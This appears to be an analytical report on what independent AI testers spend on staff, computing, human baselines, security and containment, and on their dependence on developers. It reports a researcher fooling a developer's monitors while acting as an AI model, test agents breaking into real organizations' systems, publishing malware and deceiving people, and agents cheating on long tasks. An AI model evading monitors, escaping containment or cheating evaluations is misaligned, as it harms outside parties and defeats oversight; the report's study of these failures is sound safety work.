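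Far less is public about people who leave testers for developers. Newspapers want to write about someone who gives up a well-paid job for a nonprofit, while someone who makes the opposite move usually posts a short announcement at most. The prominent cases therefore can't show whether testers gain more staff from developers than they lose to them. The evidence is better that developers are hiring outside experts in general. In June 2026 Ford listed three economists and two philosophers who had recently left universities for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, along with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had joined OpenAI. She thought access might tempt such people more than money, because so many important decisions are made inside the companies.

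Testing organizations can also offer staff an unusual form of access. An Anthropic employee can see a great deal of what happens inside Anthropic, but not the internal models of Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined the most capable internal models at all four companies for its report on early 2026, and one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for several weeks. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort. Few jobs at a developer would let someone do this and then tell the public about it.

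The freedom to publish has limits. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could review METR's criticism of its risk report before publication and had a general right to veto it. Anthropic used neither power to remove anything, and METR hopes to limit such reviews to redactions in future. Under its confidentiality policy, METR also asks its staff not to comment on developers on the basis of private information, and to avoid sweeping remarks, such as that a particular company has nothing close to a given capability, except in official communications.

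Being a nonprofit also helps with recruiting foreigners. METR says it can probably sponsor H-1B visas, a common work permit for skilled foreigners, outside the yearly limit, while most companies have to enter their candidates in a lottery. A researcher who can't get a visa through OpenAI this year may be able to start at METR, and may also stay longer, because moving to a company later would usually mean entering the lottery.

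### When one specialist leaves

When one person leaves a team of 20, the team loses 5% of its staff, but its workload doesn't shrink to match. If two people can run biological tests and one leaves, the other has to do twice as much or the organization has to accept fewer evaluations. If only one person could run them, biological testing stops. A developer with thousands of employees can often move someone from another team.

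Suppose a testing organization takes four months to find a replacement, who needs two more to leave their previous job. If the replacement then works at half speed for three months, the organization loses seven and a half months of a specialist's work. These figures are assumptions, but even a shorter gap would be serious because testers don't choose when a model is ready. OpenAI gave SecureBio one week with GPT-5.5, so a specialist who arrived a month later would have been too late to help test it.

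Some of what a departing specialist knows is also hard to pass on. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report took more than seven weeks from when METR received the confidential material to the final drafts. Anthropic shared that material with only a small team at METR, which could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a joint chat channel. If a team member had left halfway through, a colleague taking over would have needed permission to see the documents and would have missed weeks of explanation. If the specialist left to join a developer, that company would also gain someone who knows how the tester designs its tests and where they are weakest.

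A tester's accounts would show almost none of this. While a $400,000 position is vacant, the tester saves about $40,000 a month in salary and benefits, so its runway gets longer even as it becomes less able to test models.

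## What does it cost to test an AI agent, and who pays for the computing?

METR's 2024 tax return doesn't show what it spent on computing, but several research groups have published the cost of particular tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reported 21,730 attempts by AI agents at tasks such as fixing software and booking flights, which cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each. In 2026, Epoch AI used over $220,000 of computing on about 200 attempts by one model to solve open problems in mathematics, or roughly $1,100 per attempt. Much of the difference comes from how long the agents worked.

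### The cost formula

The cost of an agentic evaluation is roughly:

cost = tasks × runs per task × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + machine hours × hourly price) + human review + human baselines + task writing

A tester can reuse its tasks and human baselines for later models, but it has to pay for everything else again each time.

Input tokens are the text a model reads. Output tokens are the text it writes, including any reasoning before it acts, and they cost more. In September 2025, Kapoor and colleagues recorded prices of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, compared with $0.10 and $0.40 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A tester looking for dangerous capabilities usually has to test the most capable model, so it can't save money by choosing a cheap one.

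Machine time is the cost of the computers that run the agent's commands. It is tiny if the agent is editing a program, but can exceed the cost of the tokens if the agent is training another AI model.

The total cost also depends on the number of runs. METR (2026) measures time horizons with about 230 tasks and typically gives each model eight attempts at each one. That makes about 1,840 runs per model, which would cost about $3,680 at $2 a run and $368,000 at $200 a run.

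### Why agents reread their history

A language model keeps no memory between one call and the next. At every step, the software that operates the agent sends the model its instructions again, along with everything that has happened so far. The developer charges for all of this text as input. If the instructions are *p* tokens long and each step adds *a* tokens to the history, then over *n* steps the model reads a total of

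*n* × *p* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens. The second half of the formula grows with the square of the number of steps, so an agent that takes ten times as many steps reads nearly a hundred times as much text.

Developers reduce the cost through caching, by storing the results of processing some text and charging less when the same text is sent again. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of cached tokens at around a tenth of the normal price. Caching made little difference to the cost of a multiple-choice science test, but cached tokens were a significant part of the cost of SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in real software. The stored results can expire, in some cases after five minutes. If an agent waits an hour for an experiment to finish, whoever is running it may have to pay full price for it to read its history again.

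The software can also replace the history with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. *About FrontierMath* (2026) states that Epoch AI allows this on another of its mathematics tests, where each run is limited to one million output tokens. Compaction can save a great deal of money, but the summary may omit something the agent needs later.

### A short task and a multi-day task

Prices differ between models and change often, so this example uses round numbers. It assumes $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million cached tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The input and output prices are a third of Opus 4.1's in 2025, and the cached price reflects the usual discount. The agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions. Each step takes a minute and adds 2,000 tokens, half written by the model and half returned by its tools. The agent uses an ordinary rented computer that costs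 10 cents an hour.

| Cost of one run | 40 steps (40 minutes) | 400 steps (7 hours) | 4,000 steps (67 hours), with compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.40 | $4.00 | $41.60 |
| Cached history | $0.80 | $80.40 | $213.80 |
| Output | $1.00 | $10.00 | $100.00 |
| Machine time | $0.10 | $0.70 | $6.70 |
| **Total** | **$2.30** | **$95.10** | **$362.10** |

In the 40-step run, the largest cost is the text the model writes. The 400-step run has ten times as many steps but costs about 41 times more, and rereading the history makes up 85% of the total. Caching still saves a lot, since the 400-step run would cost $819 without it.

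Without compaction, the 4,000-step run would cost over $8,000, and its history would reach eight million tokens. The example assumes that compaction cuts the history back to 10,000 tokens after every 100 steps, so costs rise roughly in line with the number of steps. With compaction, the 400-step run would cost about $36 and the 4,000-step run about $360.

Machine time makes up a much larger share of the cost if the task requires GPUs, the specialized chips used to train and run AI models. Suppose the 4,000-step agent needs a machine with eight GPUs at $24 an hour. The machine costs $1,600 and the whole run costs about $1,955, so tokens account for only 18% of the total.

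### METR's NanoGPT study

METR (2026) found a similar split in July 2026, when it had six models work on a real research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since 2024, they have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR let each agent spend up to $10,000 on tokens and computing over five days, with access to four machines of eight GPUs each.

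In most runs, the agents' experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost, so even if all its tokens had been free, METR would still have paid about $7,000 to $9,000 for a run that used the full $10,000. METR thinks its set-up was probably wasteful, because the agents had continuous access to the GPUs and ran many experiments.

METR then had to rerun each claimed improvement at least 40 times to check it. The same training program takes slightly longer on some runs than on others, so an agent that tries hundreds of small changes will sometimes mistake a lucky run for an improvement. In the reruns, the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, while Claude Opus 4.8 had saved about 1.5% of the training time and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

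These checks were cheap because the program runs in less than 90 seconds. At $24 an hour, 40 repeats would cost about $23, excluding startup time. Repeating an agent's entire five-day run could cost another $10,000.

### How many runs are enough?

If a model's true success rate on a task is *p*, the typical error in a rate measured over *n* runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a task that the model completes half the time, eight runs give a typical error of 18 percentage points. Reducing it to 9 points takes 32 runs, which would raise the cost of the multi-day task in the example from $2,900 to $11,600.

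Errors on individual tasks tend to cancel out in an average over hundreds of them, so a tester that only wants an overall score can run each task fewer times. It needs more runs to find out whether a model can do one particular dangerous thing at all. If a model succeeds a third of the time, a single run will miss this ability in two cases out of three, while eight runs will all fail only about 4% of the time.

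Long runs also take up scarce time with the model. SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5 would have been long enough for only two 67-hour runs, one after the other. Testers can finish sooner by running many attempts in parallel, though this doesn't reduce the number of tokens used. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of virtual machines to cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours.

### A spending limit, and what it can hide

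Testers can control their costs by limiting each run. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. Testing one model could therefore cost at most $20,400.

The limit failed for the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI hadn't yet published its prices and Epoch used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that Astra's attempts had cost $545 to $572 by the time the software stopped them. Astra solved three conjectures in this run, for $870 in total. If the other 65 attempts all reached the limit, the run cost between $36,000 and $38,000. Epoch's announcement puts it at roughly $20,000, which is close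 to the planned maximum. Epoch didn't count one of the three solutions because it had cost $405, so Astra scored 2 out of 68, and the other four models solved none.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with more money. Astra solved five of the conjectures in all, but it never solved three of them for less than $300. A tester that could only afford the original limit would have missed those three. A test could miss a dangerous capability for the same reason, even though a well-funded attacker could spend more than $300 to use it.

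Cost and success also varied between attempts at the same conjecture. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271, and another in one of three attempts.

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solution costs about $10,000 on average, at $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. Across all the attempts, the cost of a solution was over $44,000, because Epoch also spent money on 172 attempts at 56 conjectures that Astra never solved. The cost of a successful run is therefore a poor guide to what a tester should budget.

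Some spending produces no usable result. Infrastructure failures ended some of Epoch's additional attempts early. Kapoor and colleagues paid for one set of runs, then had to exclude the results because the software operating the agent had leaked answers. METR set aside NanoGPT runs that began from an older record because the models probably knew about improvements people had made since.

### The cost of a human baseline

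A human baseline requires skilled people, and its cost grows in proportion to the length of the task. For the NanoGPT study, METR valued people's time at $150 an hour, based on a salary of $300,000 for a junior AI researcher. At that rate, one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $24,000. A testing organization needs several people per task because some work faster than others, and it usually has to pay even those who fail.

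Computing costs little compared with paying people to do the same tasks, at least when the tasks don't need many GPUs. Redwood Research argued in 2026 that frontier models complete tasks at the limit of their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what people would cost. At that rate, one human attempt would cost as much as about 33 runs by the agent.

Paying people by the hour doesn't guarantee a good baseline. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, reports that METR gives little weight to its data on how reliably people complete tasks, because its participants had poor incentives to finish the long ones. Bonuses for success might help, but would add to the cost. People's work is also getting harder to time. METR (2026) found that many software developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes it unclear how long any one task takes.

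Testers can instead estimate how long people would take. METR has always done this for some of its tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, the number of tasks it thought would take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. It also revised its time estimates for 26 existing tasks.

In the NanoGPT study, METR avoided paying for a baseline by using the contest's history. It estimated that competitors had put in about 1,650 hours, worth roughly $250,000. Nobody had kept full records of those hours, so METR interviewed two leading competitors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement from the code and related records. One competitor remembered spending about 40 hours on an improvement for which Claude's estimate was around 7, probably because the code didn't show all his reading and failed experiments.

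METR settled on an estimate of $2,500 of human effort for each 1% improvement. It used this to calculate an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an agent would achieve the same improvement. For Opus 4.8, the horizon was $3,300. It would be $120 if people could achieve a 1% improvement for $1,000, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The horizon therefore varies by a factor of 120 with the same agent results. Estimating the baseline saves money but introduces this uncertainty, though METR found that the two best models stayed in roughly the same order.

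A contest can also provide a baseline directly. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $70,000 grant, partly for a tournament where mathematicians would attempt some of Epoch's problems. The Erdős test didn't need a tournament because earlier mathematicians had already failed to solve the conjectures. Their failure shows that the problems are hard, but it doesn't show how many hours a solution would take.

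### Writing tasks and checking runs

Somebody has to write each task, make sure it is possible, and prevent the agent from getting a good score without doing the work. Kapoor and colleagues say that even setting up someone else's benchmark could take a person a week before their software made it easier. METR had to revise 53 old tasks and remove 15 in the same update that added 73 new ones.

Tests also become less useful as their problems are solved. In the roughly two months to 29 October 2026, people and AI systems solved 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures, a quarter of the test, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI solved many of them in a single release of over 700 proofs. Later models may learn the solutions in training, and Epoch can then compare them fairly only on the conjectures that remain unsolved.

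People also have to read at least some of the transcripts to catch cheating. In its work on early 2026, METR found cheating in several runs of long tasks that had appeared successful. Review takes longest when there is no simple right answer. In First Proof, another mathematics test that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, 30 expert referees judged 39 solutions, with two or three referees for each. The organizers would have to repeat this work for every new AI system.

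Epoch avoided most of this by requiring solutions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. This shifted part of the cost from paying people to paying for tokens. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved an Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long. A model on Epoch's test could find a correct argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean.

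### What dominates the budget?

The table combines these costs for a hypothetical tester with 200 short tasks and 30 multi-day ones, about as many tasks as METR uses. A short task takes a person one hour, and a multi-day task takes 40 hours. Their time costs $150 an hour, and each model attempts every task eight times.

| Item | 200 short tasks | 30 multi-day tasks | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
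| Computing | $3,700 | $86,900 | $2.30 and $362 per run |
| Human review | $20,000 | $72,000 | 5 minutes and 2 hours per run |
| Human baselines | $90,000 | $540,000 | Three people per task |
| Task writing | $300,000 | $360,000 | 10 and 80 hours per task |
| **Total** | **$413,700** | **$1,058,900** | |

Testing the first model costs about $1.47 million, nearly all of it for people's time. The multi-day tasks are 13% of the collection but use 96% of the computing.

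Testing the next model costs only $183,000, because the tester already has its tasks and baselines. If the tasks stay useful for ten models, the average cost per model is $312,000. If the tasks leak or become too easy after three models, the average is $613,000. Keeping tasks secret and useful for longer can therefore save a tester more than finding cheaper tokens.

If the multi-day tasks need GPUs, using the eight-GPU machine from the earlier example raises the computing cost of testing one model from about $91,000 to $473,000. The tester has to pay that again for each new model.

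### Cheaper models, more expensive tests

The price of a given level of AI capability is falling quickly. Gundlach and colleagues combined historical token prices with test results from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that, for the models offering the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. The decline was clearest in science and mathematics. For SWE-bench Verified, the data were too limited to rule out no decline.

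But over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold each year. The best models were larger and wrote much more before answering. If each token costs a tenth as much but a model needs a hundred times as many, its answers cost ten times as much.

Testers face the rising cost of testing frontier models, since few people need an outside organization to examine last year's model. If the hypothetical tester's $91,000 computing bill followed the trend for frontier models, it would be between $270,000 and $1.6 million a year later. This estimate is extrapolated from tests that mostly didn't involve agents, and the range is too wide to be much use in planning a three-year grant. But a tester that budgeted for falling prices could run out of money.

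Later evidence is mixed. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) put the median cost of running an agent through its selection of tests from Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard at only about $800. But GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, so even token prices don't always fall from one leading model to the next.

The philosopher Toby Ord has asked whether the cost of running agents is growing faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. If it were, agents would be getting more expensive compared with people. Redwood Research answers that the cost has stayed at around 3% of the human cost, and that bills have risen because the tasks are longer. This is reassuring for companies that want to replace human labour with AI, but much less helpful for testers, who have to give models longer tasks as the models improve. At a constant 3%, tasks ten times longer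 still cost ten times as much to run.

### Who pays for the computing?

METR gets its free credits in return for helping to test the developers' models, according to a New York Times profile that The Indian Express published in April 2026. Free tokens would save the hypothetical tester about $89,000 per model, which is almost half the cost of testing each later model but only 6% of the $1.47 million needed to build the tests and test the first model. If the multi-day tasks needed GPUs, free tokens would cover about 16% of the cost of testing each later model.

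A developer's credits don't pay for GPUs rented from another company, for people to attempt the tasks, or for staff to read the transcripts. They also don't pay for a rival's models, which the tester may want for comparison or to help with grading. METR, for instance, used an Anthropic model to estimate human effort in a study that also tested OpenAI's models. Testers also need to protect their credits, since METR has had some stolen.

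Even with free tokens, a tester can examine only a limited number of models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may delay its measurements or make it skip some models. METR's bottleneck is probably staff time or other costs.

Donors can pay for computing directly. Epoch can spend its July 2026 computing grant of $600,000 with any developer or on rented machines, unless the terms are narrower than the description "compute budget" suggests. At list prices, Epoch's attempts on the Erdős conjectures with GPT-6 Astra alone would have cost more than a third of the grant. The same $600,000 would cover the hypothetical tester's computing for six models, or for only one if the multi-day tasks needed GPUs.

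A client's fee can cover every cost in the formula, including staff time and a share of the cost of writing the tasks. Epoch AI, which has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't accidentally subsidize its partners. A tester that charged only for tokens and machine time would be subsidizing its clients. In the hypothetical budget, the developer of the tenth model tested would pay such a tester $91,000 for an evaluation with an average cost of $312,000, and donors would have to cover the other $221,000.

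## What must a tester spend to be trusted with unreleased models?

The hypothetical budget of $1.47 million left out security. A developer won't lend an unreleased model to a tester that seems likely to lose it, so a tester has to pay for security before it can run its first test. It needs to keep thieves out of its systems. If it tests AI agents, it also needs to keep each agent away from systems that aren't part of the test, which is called containment. In 2026, METR had a theft and Irregular had a serious containment failure.

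### What a tester has to protect

METR (2026) sorts its data into four levels. Several include API keys, which are passwords that let software use a developer's models. The last column of the table is an inference about why someone might want the data.

| Level | What METR includes | What a thief could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Public results and transcripts | Nothing new |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results on public models, and keys to those models | Free use of expensive models |
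| Sensitive model access | Outputs of unreleased models, models' hidden reasoning, and keys to models that are unreleased or lack their usual safeguards | Help that the public version of a model would refuse |
| Highly sensitive information | Model designs, training methods, release dates and incidents inside developers | Secrets worth money to rivals or investors |

SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5, with the biological filter off, would belong in the third level.

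Testers normally use an access key to send requests to the developer's computers and don't hold a copy of the model. A stolen key is less valuable than a stolen model because the developer can cancel the key. But one tester may hold keys and secrets from several competing developers, with far fewer people to guard them than any of those developers has. In 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026), a group more than four times the size of METR's entire staff.

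### What the protection costs

Part of the cost is equipment and software. METR lets staff log in only with security keys or similar hardware-based methods, and for most services only from approved computers. Those computers block programs and browser extensions that METR hasn't approved. Researchers reach unreleased models through a private network that checks their permission for each request. Another system checks activity logs from most of METR's platforms for signs of a break-in and escalates any alert not resolved within 12 hours.

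Somebody has to set all this up and answer the alerts. METR also pays outside experts for advice and has its security tested and audited at least once a year.

Secrecy also takes up researchers' time. For each evaluation of an unreleased model, METR makes a secret copy of its agent and analysis software. Only the people working on that evaluation can open the copy or read the transcripts, so a colleague who is good at tracing faults may be unable to help. Staff use the model's codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. New staff get one-to-one training in which a colleague tries to coax secrets out of them.

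METR doesn't publish an estimate of this lost time. If security took one hour a week from each of METR's 25 technical staff, the lost time would cost about $310,000 a year, based on the earlier figure of $493,700 per researcher.

### What a SOC 2 report shows

A developer can't easily inspect every tester's security itself, so it may ask for a SOC 2 report. An independent accounting firm writes the report, using criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and a tester can add confidentiality, privacy, availability or the accuracy of its data processing.

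For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the organization had suitable controls in place on a particular date. A Type II report covers a period, usually three to twelve months, and the auditor samples evidence to check whether the controls worked. An organization might pass Type I by having a rule that staff lose their accounts when they leave. For Type II, the auditor would pick some people who left and check when their accounts closed.

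METR had completed Type I by February 2026. Type II is better evidence for a developer, but it costs more because the auditor does more work and staff must keep records for months.

Auditors usually quote their fees privately. Most of the price ranges online come from companies that sell audits or compliance software, so they are a weak basis for a budget. Staff time may cost more than the fee. If one of METR's engineers spent three months preparing for an audit, that time would cost about $123,000.

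A SOC 2 report also covers only the systems an organization includes in it, and the standard criteria weren't written to establish whether a test environment could contain a capable AI agent. METR's first incident of 2026 began on a machine outside its infrastructure, a month after it described its Type I certification.

### METR's two incidents

In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud computer. A software fault left the computer open to the internet for several days, and an attacker stole a key to METR's account for public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the developer had given METR for free.

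METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed the theft sooner. Its large evaluations already used huge numbers of tokens and produced many spurious error messages. Its dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that the developer had rejected for exceeding usage limits. And because METR wasn't paying, its usage had no natural ceiling, and the developer offered no way to set a limit on that kind of key. A large bill or a failed card payment might have exposed the theft earlier.

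The developer bore the loss, though running the models probably cost it less than $600,000. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* notes that other victims might have had to pay. A $600,000 bill would have been about 7% of METR's 2024 spending. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, and METR and its security consultant, Calif, found that the attacker had taken nothing beyond the one key.

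In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers probed METR's public systems and tried to deceive its staff. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. METR turned off nearly all its public services and cut off staff access to sensitive data while it investigated. Its 25 technical staff cost about $54,000 per working day at the earlier rate, although many of them could presumably have done other work during the investigation.

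At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished results through one of its public services. The database also held some sensitive model data that METR had put there by mistake. METR took the service down during the first alarm, then restored it a few days later without noticing the fault. An independent researcher later found and reported the fault, and METR paid them a reward. The attackers had tried the same service in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the fault or seen any private data.

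This is largely METR's own account, and several AI companies saw it before publication and suggested minor changes to the wording. METR depends on those companies' trust, which gives it a reason to play the incidents down. However, METR described a restored fault and a mislabelled database more candidly than it needed to if it only wanted to reassure readers.

METR has since hired a security lead and bought more of Calif's time, and it plans to hire a full-time security engineer. It moved its public services to separate systems so that a mistake in one of them can't expose internal data. It also shut down systems it no longer needed and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys. It hasn't said what any of this cost.

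### Keeping the tested agent contained

To find out whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, a tester gives it a fictional target and turns off the safeguards that would normally make it refuse. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations from test environments that were run by Irregular and unintentionally connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and because of a misunderstanding, neither company knew about the connection.

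In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of the real organization's data. In another case, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic found the incidents only in late July, when it reviewed its past tests after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Two of the three organizations hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

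*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI had also compromised outside systems during Irregular's tests. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three websites during an Irregular test in May, according to Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

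The total number of incidents is unclear, and Irregular has not published a count. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario, while Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that a shared cause doesn't make several incidents into one.

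Reading transcripts by hand is an expensive way to catch such rare events. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system. Staff reading a random 1% of the transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. For a 95% chance, they would have needed to read 39%, or about 55,000 transcripts. At five minutes each and $150 an hour, that would cost about $690,000. Five minutes is optimistic, because Irregular says the problem usually appeared late in a run, often after hundreds of steps.

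Automatic monitoring costs less but is hard to do well here. Irregular points out that ordinary security software flags most of what a model does in a hacking test, because the model is meant to attack something. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of Anthropic's runs, staff would have to review about 1,400 false alarms to find the six real cases.

To stop an agent in time, a monitor may also need to follow everything the agent has done so far. The 400-step run in the earlier example cost $95. At the same prices, an AI monitor would add about $4 if it read the finished transcript once, but about $84 if it reread the whole history at every step.

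Monitoring may still detect problems too late. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in a test it ran 122 times, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*. In ten runs, models went beyond the limits of the test, and some tried to deceive real people. The institute's monitoring detected the problem on 28 July, three days after the first incident. This was much faster than the three months in Anthropic's earliest case, but the models had already contacted outsiders.

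Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations and then resumed them with new conditions. By default, the tester must run the agent in an environment connected only to the model, and check that isolation before every evaluation. It should have the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close supervision, and confirm that each task is possible, since agents that can't complete a task are more likely to stray. The instructions must state what is off limits, and a live monitor must be able to end the run.

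These checks reduce the time left for testing. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation involving thousands of runs, so a full day of checks would take a third to half of that time. Irregular has also promised more human review and a new internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, both of which add to its costs.

Sealing the environment may also make the results less useful, because real attackers use the internet. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), it has cut off access entirely until it has a new process for keeping models contained.

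### Liability and insurance

The organizations the models attacked had not agreed to take part in any test. The Record notes that the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. In August, Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer Martin's questions about whether any victims were considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch.

It isn't obvious who would have to pay. Irregular provided the environment, but Anthropic wrote the instructions that told Claude it had no internet access. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand, watched the tests live or reviewed the records more thoroughly. It says it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own, but that doesn't settle a legal claim.

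A contract can say which company must cover claims from outsiders. A small tester would want the developer to cover them, but it may have little bargaining power. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, also advises companies to check whether their contracts with evaluation vendors require notice of incidents that affect them. The firm notes that the company that caused the harm may hold the main evidence of it. A tester therefore has to keep detailed logs and pay for lawyers who can decide whom to tell about an incident and how soon.

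In the earlier runway example, a $2 million settlement would cut the tester's 12 months to 8, before any legal fees.

Insurance could spread the risk, but testers don't publish the terms of their policies. Cyber insurance commonly covers break-ins to the policyholder's own systems and claims from people whose data it held. It less clearly covers a claim from an outside party whose systems the tester's agent attacked. Insurers often exclude deliberate acts, and the tester did intend the agent to attack something, even though it never meant to harm the outside party. A long dispute over whether the exclusion applies could use up a small tester's savings even if the tester eventually won.

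### Why small testers pay more per person

Many security costs depend little on how many people a tester employs. The following example uses assumed prices. The tester's total spending is $500,000 a year per staff member, and its staff includes two security specialists, whom it needs whatever its size.

| Yearly cost | 10 staff | 35 staff | 100 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two security specialists | $700,000 | $700,000 | $700,000 |
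| Consultants and security tests | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| SOC 2 audit | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Monitoring and separate systems | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Equipment and licences, at $3,000 each | $30,000 | $105,000 | $300,000 |
| Lost time, at $12,000 each | $120,000 | $420,000 | $1,200,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,150,000** | **$1,525,000** | **$2,500,000** |
| Cost per member of staff | $115,000 | $43,600 | $25,000 |
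| Share of budget | 23% | 9% | 5% |

The larger tester would probably need more than two specialists. Five would raise its total to $3.55 million, still only 7% of its budget. The smallest could employ no specialists and spend an extra $150,000 on consultants instead. That would reduce its total to $600,000, or 12% of its budget, but nobody on its staff would be responsible for answering alerts at night.

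The example excludes insurance and the cost of containing each agent. A tester that runs few evaluations would spend less on monitoring them, but it would still have to build and maintain a secure environment.

### Should developers demand the same security from every tester?

The case for strict requirements is strongest for containment, because the people at risk are outsiders who can't judge a tester's precautions. Some of the precautions are also cheap, and a tester with ten staff can check whether a machine is online. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures".

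A requirement based on a tester's size or spending would be harder to defend. Irregular, with a reported valuation of $450 million according to ComplexDiscovery, would have met it, but many smaller testers would not. A developer would learn more by inspecting the test environment than by asking how much the tester spends on security.

Excluding small testers could also make failures more widespread. Four competing developers were using Irregular when its environments had the same problem. If high fixed costs left only two or three testers in business, more developers would depend on each one, and there would be fewer independent opinions about any model. But each additional tester with access to an unreleased model is another place secrets could leak from, and a serious leak could make developers less willing to work with any tester.

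A developer could also use security as an excuse to refuse a tester whose conclusions it dislikes. Published requirements that apply to everyone would make such a refusal easier to challenge.

One compromise is to base the requirements on the access a tester gets. Anthropic's conditions apply to organizations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, not to customers who use its ordinary products. A tester that asks a model written questions about biology needs to protect its keys and results, but it needs much less containment than one that lets an agent attack a simulated company.

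Small testers could start with public models, which would cost less. But they would then see each model only after its release, too late for their findings to affect the developer's decision to release it. Testers could reduce the cost of earlier access by sharing security services with each other or by working on the developer's own secure machines. On those machines, however, the developer could watch what they tried and stop their work.

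## How much do testers depend on a few developers?

Only the developer of an unreleased model can give testers access to it, so only OpenAI could have let SecureBio test GPT-5.5 before its release. Only a handful of companies build models that a frontier tester would want to examine. METR names five developers that have given it access and free tokens: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR's home page also lists xAI.

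Each of these companies decides whether to invite a tester, what to show it and when the work must end. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's safety framework committed the company to working with outside evaluators if it judged that a model needed deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The paper gave OpenAI 25% for its commitment to having third parties replicate its evaluations.

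SB 315, a 2026 Illinois law, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). This should create paid work for auditors, but developers can still choose which auditor to hire, and an auditor may be able to check compliance without testing any models.

### Why the developer usually has the stronger position

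If a developer and a tester can't agree on terms, the developer can rely on its own staff, hire another tester, ask a government institute, or release the model without an outside test. But the tester can't get the same model from anyone else.

The difference in income makes the relationship even less equal. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion pays $500,000 for an evaluation by a tester with annual income of $10 million. The fee is 5% of the tester's income but 0.001% of the developer's revenue. If the contract ended, the tester might have to employ one fewer researcher.

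A tester has more bargaining power when nobody else can do the work. SecureBio has unpublished biology tasks and scores from human specialists, which a developer can't quickly copy. Demand for good safety tests already exceeded supply in July 2024, so Anthropic offered to pay outside organizations to build new evaluations, according to *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks*, a French news report. But rare expertise helps a tester bargain only if the developer wants to know the results.

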